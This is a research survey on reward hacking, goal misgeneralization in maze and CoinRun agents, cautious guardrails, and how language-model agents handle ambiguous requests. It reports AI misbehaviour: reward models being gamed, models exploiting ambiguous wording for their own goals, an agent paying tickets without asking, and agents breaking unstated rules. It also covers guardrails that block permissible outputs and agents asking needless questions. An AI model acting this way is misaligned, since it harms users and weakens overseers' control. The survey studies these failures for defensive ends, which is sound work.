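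Afrin and Shihab tested six ways of choosing among 32 attempted solutions to school maths problems, using five reward models. The plain average picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, and the two cautious rules for 10.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least one attempt was correct for about 37% of the problems, so every method failed on most of the problems it could have got right. Using five reward models instead of one improved results by less than three percentage points on average. The small language model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time, so the test is weak evidence about stronger systems.

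Other recent work applies caution during training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the worst-case rule to a method that trains a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It trains several versions of the chatbot, calculates the reward that each version implies, and uses the lowest. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on stored data can increase reward hacking when the chatbot later learns from new answers. If the reward models disagree during this later stage, a chatbot that maximises their average quickly finds answers like B, which only some of the models score too highly.

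*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces a reward when an agent's value estimates disagree or when human ratings vary. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds with simulated raters. The method explicitly assumes that large errors in the reward come with high measured uncertainty. Answer C violates that assumption because its five scores are identical and all 7 points too high.

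### Judging an act by its risk under every plausible hypothesis

A system can be cautious only about harm and otherwise pursue its task freely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee whose members have different theories that all fit the data. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an act is harmful, the majority may overrule the member who is right. Using the highest risk that any member predicts avoids this, because that figure can't be lower than the true risk.

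In practice some theories are much less plausible than others. Bengio and colleagues rank them by probability and add up the probabilities from the top. They keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the running total, then use the highest risk among those kept. The example below sets α at 0.1.

| Theory | Probability | Running total | Share of running total | Kept | Predicted risk of harm |
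|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 100% | yes | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 85% | 29% | yes | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 95% | 10.5% | yes | 30% |
| 4 | 5% | 100% | 5% | no | 90% |

The probability-weighted average risk is 8.6%, while the cautious estimate is 30%. If the developer accepts a risk of up to 10%, averaging allows the act but the cautious rule blocks it. Lowering α to 0.05 would include the fourth theory and raise the cautious estimate to 90%.

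If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. If it does, the cautious estimate is never too low. This guarantee requires the true theory to be among the hypotheses from the start, so it doesn't apply if the search missed it.

The rule can also handle ambiguity that data would not resolve, as in the diamond task. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when the sensors record harm. Their relative probability stays the same as long as the sensors work, so a small enough α is likely to keep both theories in the set. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the system can then refuse to tamper even once.

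*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety instructions with several possible meanings. A separate AI system, called Scientist AI, lists plausible interpretations of the instruction, estimates the probability that a proposed act would violate at least one of them, and blocks the act if that probability is too high. It can also refer the decision to a person. But the paper also recommends averaging the risk over interpretations, which in the example above would allow an act that the cautious rule blocks.

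*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer version, which compares answering a question with declining to answer. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. Raising the risk from 1% to 2%, for instance, adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. This comparison is useful when silence is also dangerous, as it could be when someone asks how to treat a poisoning. However, the system combines all its explanations of the data into a single estimate, so it is closer to averaging than to the cautious rule.

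Bengio and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, their training method is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They measure danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so the argument doesn't cover hazards that can't be inferred from that data. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The method depends on a step that separates facts about the world from things people have merely said, and that step exists only as a list of requirements.

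### The cost in usefulness

Bengio and colleagues tested their cautious rule in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. At that level, a theory with almost no support can block an act.

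When α was close to zero, the rule blocked almost every act, so the agent had few explosions but got little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to one. Intermediate values gave results similar to averaging the risk, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Even a guardrail with access to the true rewards did badly if it allowed a 10% risk per act, because 25 such acts in a row carry a 93% risk of at least one explosion. A developer therefore has to set the limit per act based on the risk over the whole series.

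More data will not necessarily make the rule less strict, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless acts. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, but they leave the problem open.

Some losses are unavoidable even when the developer has stated exactly what to forbid. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text and a program that checks its outputs. The program can block everything forbidden and allow everything else only if an algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, so a program that blocks every output they forbid must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not show how often this would affect users, who might never need most of the blocked outputs.

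## Do trained agents pursue the wrong goal less often?

Keeping several readings open is only worthwhile if the trained agent then behaves better. One experiment, by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), tested this directly in the platform game *CoinRun*, where agents learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. In their five-step method, the agent formed two readings of its goal, let a person choose between them and acted on the answer.

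1. The agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly right, and stored the images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward information there.
3. An early version of ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions. One amounted to "reach the right-hand end" and the other to "get the coin".
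4. A person saw a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels of the new kind, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers then tested it on 50,000 new levels and compared it with three other agents.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
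| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Follows the candidate that the person chose | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident, which can happen because the coin often lies on the way to the right. Standard training raised that rate by less than four percentage points, perhaps only because the agent had learned to avoid monsters and pits. The agent that followed the chosen candidate beat the accidental rate by 16 points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall and never went back for the coin behind it, while the other agent did. The paper does not report how often this happened.

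The agent that averaged the two candidate readings got half of the improvement over standard training without asking anyone. So the gain came partly from having a second reading and partly from knowing which one was right.

### How much the CoinRun result shows

With 50,000 test levels, luck in the choice of levels could shift these percentages by only a fraction of a point. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much luck in training could shift them. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the standard agent got no extra practice on the new levels. The extra 100,000 steps were few compared with the original 200 million, but a fairer test would have given the standard agent the same practice with "reach the right-hand end" as its reward.

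The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some of these failures may be due to a lack of skill, such as running into a monster on the way to the coin, and others may have happened because the agent was still pursuing the old goal. The researchers did not include an agent trained from the start with the coin in random places, which would have shown how high a score was possible.

A study of other agents makes it plausible that an old goal could survive further training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They had each agent choose between pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. A red cross leaves open whether the goal is "red things" or "crosses", and the agents tended to follow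 shape more than colour. Features of the first object kept some of their value after training on the second, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Something similar may have happened in CoinRun, where the agent had spent nearly all its training running to the right.

The experiment also covers only one game with two clearly separate readings, one of them intended. Even CoinRun seems to have a third reading, since the agent's critic was earlier found to favour positions next to the wall. A person could pick the right picture at a glance because one of them showed the coin. If the two candidates had been badly formed, the question might have had no good answer.

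ACE was proprietary, so other researchers could not easily repeat the work. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, had a patent pending and that Armstrong had seen good progress with about half of the 50 levels. According to the paper, the 59% that Kahn called the previous best result was the score of the researchers' own standard agent. No independent replication appears to have followed. Daniels and colleagues published a version of ACE in 2025, which should make replication easier, but they tested it only on classifiers. Several of them had also worked on the CoinRun experiment.

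Their test on language models comes closest to the problem of an agent with the wrong goal. In the diamond task, a model has to tell a safe diamond from one that only looks safe to the sensors, and ACE did almost as well as the best method. About 10% of the untrusted examples were false successes, which fits the lower bound of 0.1 that the researchers gave ACE. A developer who did not know how often the agent tampered could try to estimate the bound from the loss on held-out examples, but the researchers tested that procedure only on images. The untrusted examples were also generally harder than the trusted ones, so the heads might disagree about difficult cases that involved no tampering. The test measures how well a monitor recognises false successes, and does not show that an agent trained with that monitor would stop tampering.

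### Training on the levels that separate the goals

A developer can also try to settle the ambiguity during training. In CoinRun, including a small share of levels with a misplaced coin, and rewarding the agent correctly on them, greatly improved its behaviour. But such levels may be even rarer, and the developer may not know which they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose searching during training for levels on which the agent has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible score. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese has high regret exactly when the cheese is somewhere else.

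The reward function here is the same in every level, and the regret varies from level to level. A cautious agent might instead minimise regret across several readings before its user has chosen one.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose total reward per level is between 0 and 1, and let

- α be the share of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy,
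- β be their share in deployment,
- C be a loss that pursuing the proxy can exceed on each of those levels, and
- ε be how far below the best possible average training may stop.

If α is no larger than ε, some policy is good enough to pass training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it falls more than β × C short of the best policy.

The proof constructs such a policy. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes, training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 in average reward, and C is 0.8. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in 99% of training mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the rest, so its average is within 0.01 of the best and training may accept it. In deployment it falls short by more than 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The theorem does not show that training will find this policy, only that the average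 training reward does not rule it out.

The second theorem concerns *minimax regret*. An adversary chooses the mixture of levels on which the policy does worst, and training looks for the policy with the smallest regret under that mixture:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is a mixture of levels and G is the average regret of policy π on it. Any policy within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels there.

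The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's average regret would be above 0.8. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Training with a tolerance of 0.02 must therefore find a policy whose regret is at most 0.02 under every mixture of mazes, including the deployment mixture. This holds however rare the informative mazes were at the start, as long as the adversary can choose them.

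If the agent cannot see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee becomes weaker. It also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst mixture.

Maximising the worst-case reward would not give the same protection. Suppose the cheese is walled off in one maze. Every policy scores zero there, so an adversary that minimises reward would pick that maze, and the agent would learn nothing about cheese or corners. Regret in that maze is zero because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximises regret would pick a maze where the agent's choice matters.

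### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They mainly measured the agent's reward on those levels. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be before ordinary training produced the intended behaviour.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
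| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In the third maze, an agent needed a key for each chest. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so it made sense to collect every key. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, and an agent that had learned to value keys wasted time collecting ones it could not use.

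In practice, an adversary cannot consider every possible mixture of levels. The researchers tried two adversaries. The simpler one samples levels from the usual training mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. The other, ACCEL, also randomly changes the levels it has kept, which gives it a larger supply of useful levels.

Both usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above their share in the original mixture. In the corner maze, every version prevented goal misgeneralization when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mixture, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL worked in all three mazes at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible score for each level.

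Without that program, the adversary has to estimate regret by taking the highest score the agent has ever achieved on a level and subtracting its current average. Suppose the best possible score is 1, but the agent has never scored more than 0.3 and now averages 0.3. Its true regret is 0.7, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary drops the level that the agent most needs to train on. This is probably why ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests when it used such estimates. With only three chests in a distinguishing level, the agent seldom reached a high score by chance.

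So current methods only partly achieve the ideal that the theorem describes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) continues the work on better estimates of regret. It also notes that the theoretical guarantee applies once the agent and the adversary have reached an equilibrium, in which neither can improve by changing its strategy alone. A better estimate of regret does not ensure that training reaches this equilibrium.

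The simpler adversary can only find distinguishing levels that already exist in the original mixture. When there were none, ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralization if its random changes were able to create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. This requires the developer to allow the right kind of change, which may be easy for the cheese's position but hard for a feature nobody has thought of.

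### The reward must be right where it matters

Minimax regret also depends on the reward being correct on the rare levels that separate the goals. That was a safe assumption in the mazes, because the program knew where the cheese was. It is much less safe when the developer's reward is ambiguous. Suppose the reward comes from a model that people trained by rating ordinary mazes, and the model has learned to reward reaching the corner. A mouse that goes to the cheese then has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, and the adversary will supply more of those mazes until the mouse prefers the corner. The method would train the unwanted goal into the agent more thoroughly than ordinary training does.

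Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later work could treat the goal as underspecified on the distinguishing levels. A developer would want to keep several readings of the goal in that situation.

A language model might supply the missing judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused the training of a maze agent, showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of the agent's behaviour, and asked how its goal might fail to carry over to other mazes. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. This is encouraging, although they had told the model what kind of problem to look for.

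They next ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of its routes. GPT-4 Turbo chose the route shown second in 56% of pairs, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

The results depended on how much the position of the cheese varied in those original mazes. The researchers placed it at random within a region in the upper right corner, and changed the size of the region between runs. The new reward improved the agent's behaviour at seven of the region sizes, most of all at size 4. It did not help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the same place. Even a reward that correctly favours cheese gives an agent no reason to change its behaviour if the cheese never moves. This may be why the CoinRun experiment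 needed both the person's choice and a last step in which the agent practised on the new levels.

### Asking an expert in unfamiliar situations

If a developer can't find the informative levels before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The agent had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. It could ask for help from an expert, a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Each time it asked, the expert chose its move for one step.

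The researchers first made the agent ask for help when it was unsure of its next move, for example when even its most likely move had a low probability. They tried five such measures of uncertainty, and with each one the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin. It was seldom unsure when it met the coin in the middle of a level, because it had learned to run past it, so its uncertainty gave little warning that it had the wrong goal.

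They then used a program that learns what ordinary game situations look like and flags anything far from them. It worked better with the agent's internal summary of the screen than with the screen image itself. But asking the expert for help at random moments did about as well as the better version, and clearly beat the five measures of uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because many came early, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

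To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask. Both learned on the test levels, which a real developer would not have. One received the screen image, and the other received only the agent's internal summary.

| Input to the program | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
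| Agent's internal summary | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

Both did much better than every other method, but only the first had learned to ask about coins. The second asked near ledges, where coins often lay and where the expert could guide the agent's jumps. The most likely explanation is that the agent's internal summary did not include the coin. The agent had not needed that information in training, since running right was enough.

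This matters for any method that builds its candidates on top of an existing agent. If the agent has discarded information about the coin, no head that reads only its internal summary can learn "get the coin". Armstrong and colleagues' method avoids this problem by working from the game images.

This kind of help also doesn't change the agent's goal. The expert's moves replaced the agent's own but did not retrain it, so it would still ignore the next coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that later agents learn from the expert's moves.

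The same four researchers later compared many ways of asking for help in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. Each request carried a penalty, and they scored every method over a range of penalties. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the stronger ones. In 10 of the 19, a program trained with access to the test conditions did far better than the practical methods. Such programs generally did better when they observed the environment itself than when they had only the agent's internal state, in line with the CoinRun result.

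That benchmark's CoinRun example uses harder levels but keeps the coin in the same position. It therefore mainly tests whether an agent can detect that it lacks skill, which is easier than detecting a wrong goal. The experts were also programs, unlike human experts, who can get tired or misunderstand the request.

There is also a theoretical case for asking. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that starts with no knowledge and can make mistakes it can never undo. Without help, it has no reliable way to succeed, because it cannot tell whether an untried action would lead to permanent success or permanent disaster. The paper proves that if a mentor shows the right action on request, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the share of steps on which it asks can both shrink towards zero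 over time.

The progress may be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

Halving this bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps with one number per situation, and about four million times as many with ten.

The proof also assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one applies to others that are close. If the measure ignored coins, a level with the coin in the middle would count as familiar, so the agent would not ask, and the assumption behind the guarantee would fail. Trinh and colleagues' agent had a similar problem.

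### What each approach needs

No study has compared these methods in the same game, so their scores can't be ranked. They do make different demands on the developer.

| Approach | What the developer must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidate rewards | Unlabelled levels that separate the goals, and a person to choose | Before further training |
| Minimax regret | Levels that separate the goals, with a correct reward on each | During training |
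| Language-model preferences | Routes that the model can judge, and some variation in the training levels | During training |
| Asking an expert | An expert on call, and a way to recognise unfamiliar situations | During use |

Minimax regret suits a developer who can state the goal correctly for any level but does not know which levels matter. This may be the case with a robot in a simulator. If the developer's own reward leaves the goal open, someone has to judge the new situations, and choosing between two pictures is a very easy way to do so. Asking an expert is the only one of the four methods that does not require the informative situations in advance, but it is also the only one that needs somebody to stay available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention it as an option when training contains no such situations.

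Two of these approaches could also complement each other. An agent with both CoinRun candidates could ask for guidance whenever they favor different moves, which would happen near a misplaced coin and seldom at the wall. It would not need to detect that the situation is unusual or have low confidence in its next move. Nobody seems to have tested such an agent, and it could ask the right question only if "get the coin" was among its candidates.

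## Do language models keep several readings of a request?

The agents in mazes and platform games learned their goals from rewards. People usually tell a language model what they want in words, and a short sentence can have two readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a request to a film database, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Suppose the database contains four films.

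| Film | Genre | Budget | If the budget applies to both | If it applies only to thrillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Horror | 20M | show | show |
| B | Horror | 5M | leave out | show |
| C | Thriller | 20M | show | show |
| D | Thriller | 60M | leave out | leave out |

The readings disagree only about film B. A language model can respond in four ways.

- It can silently choose a reading and show, for example, A and C. A user who wanted every horror film gets no hint that B is missing.
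- It can show the same two films and state its assumption that the budget applies to both genres. The user can then correct it.
- It can ask whether the budget applies to horror films too, and show nothing until the user replies.
- It can return both readings, each with its own list of films.

Language models often choose one reading of a request without telling the user, and the choice may not be in the user's interest. Saparina and Lapata cite earlier work in which models exploited ambiguous wording to advance their own goals over the user's.

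### Training a model to answer every reading

Saparina and Lapata trained a model to respond in the fourth way. The model first reasons about whether the request is ambiguous, then writes up to five interpretations, each followed by an answer that fits it. Because it writes these pairs in sequence, it can make each one different from the earlier ones. The training data need only list the valid answers to each request, not the interpretations. Such lists arise naturally when annotators answer the same question differently.

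The model produces 16 responses to each training request, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. The reward for a response takes four steps to calculate.

1. Compare every answer in the response with every valid answer. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if both queries return the same result and 0 if they don't. For answers in ordinary prose, it is a measure of word overlap between 0 and 1.
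2. Match the model's answers to the valid ones, using each answer at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. If the request is ambiguous, divide that total by the number of valid answers. This is *recall*.
4. If the request has only one valid answer, divide the total by the number of answers the model gave. This is *precision*.

The film request has two valid queries. A response with only one of them scores 1/2, even if it repeats that query, because each valid query can match only once. A response with both scores 1. Adding a third, useless query doesn't lower the score, so recall alone would encourage the model to pad its list. Precision on clear requests discourages padding. "Show thrillers with a 20M budget" has one reading, so a response that adds a spurious query to the correct one scores only 1/2.

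The comparison uses query results, so it can distinguish two readings only if their queries return different results on the database. Without film B, both queries would return A and C and would count as the same answer. The diversification methods for image classifiers similarly depended on their target images.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B Instruct, a small model with four billion parameters, on two datasets. Abg-CoQA contains questions, asked mid-conversation, about a passage, and Ambrosia contains database requests like the one about films. Abg-CoQA has 5,727 clear examples and only 741 ambiguous ones, so the researchers repeated the ambiguous ones until they made up three-quarters of the training examples. They did the same for Ambrosia. They used a third dataset, AmbiQT, only for testing. It has 1,954 ambiguous requests to real, more complicated databases.

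The table shows *full coverage*, the share of ambiguous requests for which a response included every valid answer.

| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, 4 billion parameters | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Instructions only, 235 billion parameters | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Imitating correct outputs, 4 billion | 20.3% | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| Reward for recall and precision, 4 billion | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |

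The small model with the new reward beat a model almost 60 times its size that was only told to look for ambiguity. Imitation worked fairly well on Ambrosia but not at all on AmbiQT, probably because the model had learned the habits of one dataset. Sampling many answers from an untrained model didn't recover the missing readings. The repeated answers in the earlier programming example had the same limitation.

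The model still treated some clear requests as ambiguous. On clear questions in Abg-CoQA, only 40.7% of its answers matched the valid one, compared with 40.6% before training, so the precision reward seems to have had little effect there. Part of the reason may be that training scored answers by word overlap, while the final test used a language model as judge. On clear requests in Ambrosia, 74.7% of its answers were valid. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are better than a silent wrong choice when safety matters. That seems right for an occasional request, but a user who regularly gets two or three answers to a plain question may stop reading the interpretations.

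Those interpretations have to be accurate because the user relies on them to choose. Annotators judged that the interpretation fitted its answer in about 90% of 172 pairs. In some of the failures, the model described a reading correctly but then wrote a query for something else. In others, its interpretation was only that the question was ambiguous, and its answer was "Unknown".

A method that asks clarifying questions averaged 75.1% similarity to the valid answers on Abg-CoQA, compared with 83.0% for the interpretation and answer pairs. The two methods used different language models, so the gap doesn't show that listing readings is better than asking.

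### When the agent can act only once

Running both queries is harmless when they only display films. If the user had written "delete" instead of "show", running both would remove A, B and C, which would be a mistake if the budget applied to both genres. The list of readings is still useful, because it shows that A and C would be deleted under either one. An agent could delete those two and leave B until the user decides.

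Many requests have no such common part. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), She, Liang and Kang describe an agent that pays a user's overdue tickets after the user tells it to "handle" a request. The user might have wanted it to reject the request or just report it, and an agent can't both pay and refuse to pay. The researchers call acting on one of several plausible readings without asking *interpretation-level misalignment*. They think the agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what to do with them.

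She and colleagues also built a monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks the action if the context does not support the reading behind it over other readings. On one set of recorded actions, the monitor misjudged 2.1% of the misaligned ones, compared with 44.3% for a language model that judged them without a set procedure. These figures also include actions with the wrong tool or the wrong details, so they don't show how well the monitor catches ambiguous requests specifically.

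Listing readings also gets harder in long tasks. An agent that meets three independent choices like the one about the budget has eight combinations to carry forward, and each may require different work. Asking at each choice keeps the task to a single path, but someone has to be there to answer.

### How much do agents recover by asking?

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent can ask for missing details. They took long tasks that agents could already do at least in part, such as using online tools, repairing software or doing office work in a simulated company. A language model removed one or two details from each, which produced 285 incomplete tasks. In trial runs, agents always failed at 121 of them, had mixed results on 94, and reliably guessed what was missing on 70.

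Pu and colleagues distinguish requests that lack information from requests that have several complete readings, and they test only the first kind. If the film request said "with the agreed budget", for instance, any figure would fit, so a model could not list every possible answer.

The agents in the experiment could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details and revealed them only if asked. The table shows the share of 100 online-tool tasks that each agent completed at least once in three attempts.

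| Model | All details | Details missing | Missing, but can ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three models score 100% in the first column because the researchers chose tasks that those three could complete. Asking recovered between 43% and 67% of what each model had lost. Someone who runs a task only once would see lower success rates than these.

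On the office tasks, asking raised success by only 4 to 7 percentage points. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rose from 69% to 91%. The other three models tested asked in 12% of attempts or fewer, and none gained more than 4 points.

### What do unnecessary questions cost?

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on the online-tool tasks, but GPT-5.2 asked an average of 1.7 questions per attempt and Sonnet only 0.8. A language model that reviewed the conversations found excessive questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included any questions, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models.

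Pu and colleagues also measured the effect of telling Sonnet different things about how busy its user was on its average score for partial progress. Without questions, that score was 39.3%.

| What Sonnet was told about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
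| Sitting and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about one point for every nine questions. The next 80 questions added 2.3 points, or one for every 35. Whether those last questions are worthwhile depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, as in the earlier rule for when to ask, and Pu and colleagues did not assign a value to the user's time. But a short note in the prompt describing a very busy user cut the number of questions by a third, so a developer can adjust how often the model asks without retraining it.

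The study also found that agents could do worse when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file" than when it was deleted. They often made a confident wrong assumption about the vague phrase, but recognised a complete gap more easily. The film request has no gap at all, so agents may be least likely to question requests of this kind.

### Do agents notice the problem?

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied *deep research agents*, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. To see what people leave out of their questions, they compared the first and final versions of 176 questions that three junior researchers had asked one of these agents. The first versions most often lacked a limit on scope, a technical term or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from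 questions in three existing benchmarks and scored the resulting reports by how well they answered the original questions.

The table gives results for about 500 questions from one benchmark, ResearchQA, after the researchers removed all three kinds of information. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither | Score, original question | Score, vague question |
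|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

GPT-5.4's 18.1% was the highest rate of asking in any condition of the study, and in many conditions no agent asked. Stated assumptions were more common on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, where 51% of DR Tulu's reports on the vaguest questions included them.

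One question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the study, citations supported the reports' claims about as well when such details were missing, so a reader who checked the sources would not discover that the report was about the wrong situation.

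The figures probably overstate how much the agents overlooked. A question about tranexamic acid and bleeding in general is broader than the original but still complete, so answering it as written is reasonable. Pu and colleagues excluded tasks that had turned into a different, valid task in this way. Wen and colleagues checked that each new question sounded natural and lacked the right information, but this doesn't establish that a careful reader would have asked for more.

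Stating an assumption did not seem to help. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than those in which the agent gave no sign of noticing a problem. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have recognised only the more serious omissions, in which case the assumptions didn't cause the lower scores. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption: the user can see it and object. Correcting a wrong assumption takes a few seconds with a list of films but much longer with a research report, which the agent may have to start again.

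### The software around the model

An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with each of four harnesses on 48 computer tasks, including setting access permissions on folders and writing reports from sales records. Each task had a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either missing or open to several interpretations. Each pairing of model and harness attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

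No one answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much a reply would have helped. When an agent asked for information, they replaced that run's result with the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. For example, if an agent asks in a quarter of its attempts at an incomplete task, fails the other attempts, and succeeds 80% of the time with full information, its estimated success rate is 20%. The method assumes that one reply restores everything that was missing.

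Agents succeeded at 76.5% of attempts on the complete tasks. The table shows what happened on the others.

| What was unclear | Several interpretations | With replies (estimate) | Missing | With replies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents did worse when the goal was missing than when it had several interpretations, but replies would have helped them more when it was missing, by 24 points compared with 7. The most likely explanation is that agents ask a question when they have no goal, but start working when an ambiguous goal gives them something to work on. This fits the finding about vague phrases, and it gives less reason to hope that models will ask about rival readings without special training.

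When constraints were missing, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but they broke an unstated rule in every task they finished. One request, for example, no longer said that certain material was off limits. This result is partly due to the scoring, which counts rules that nobody had told the agent about. It is more useful as a warning to users, because an agent has little reason to ask about a restriction that the request never mentions.

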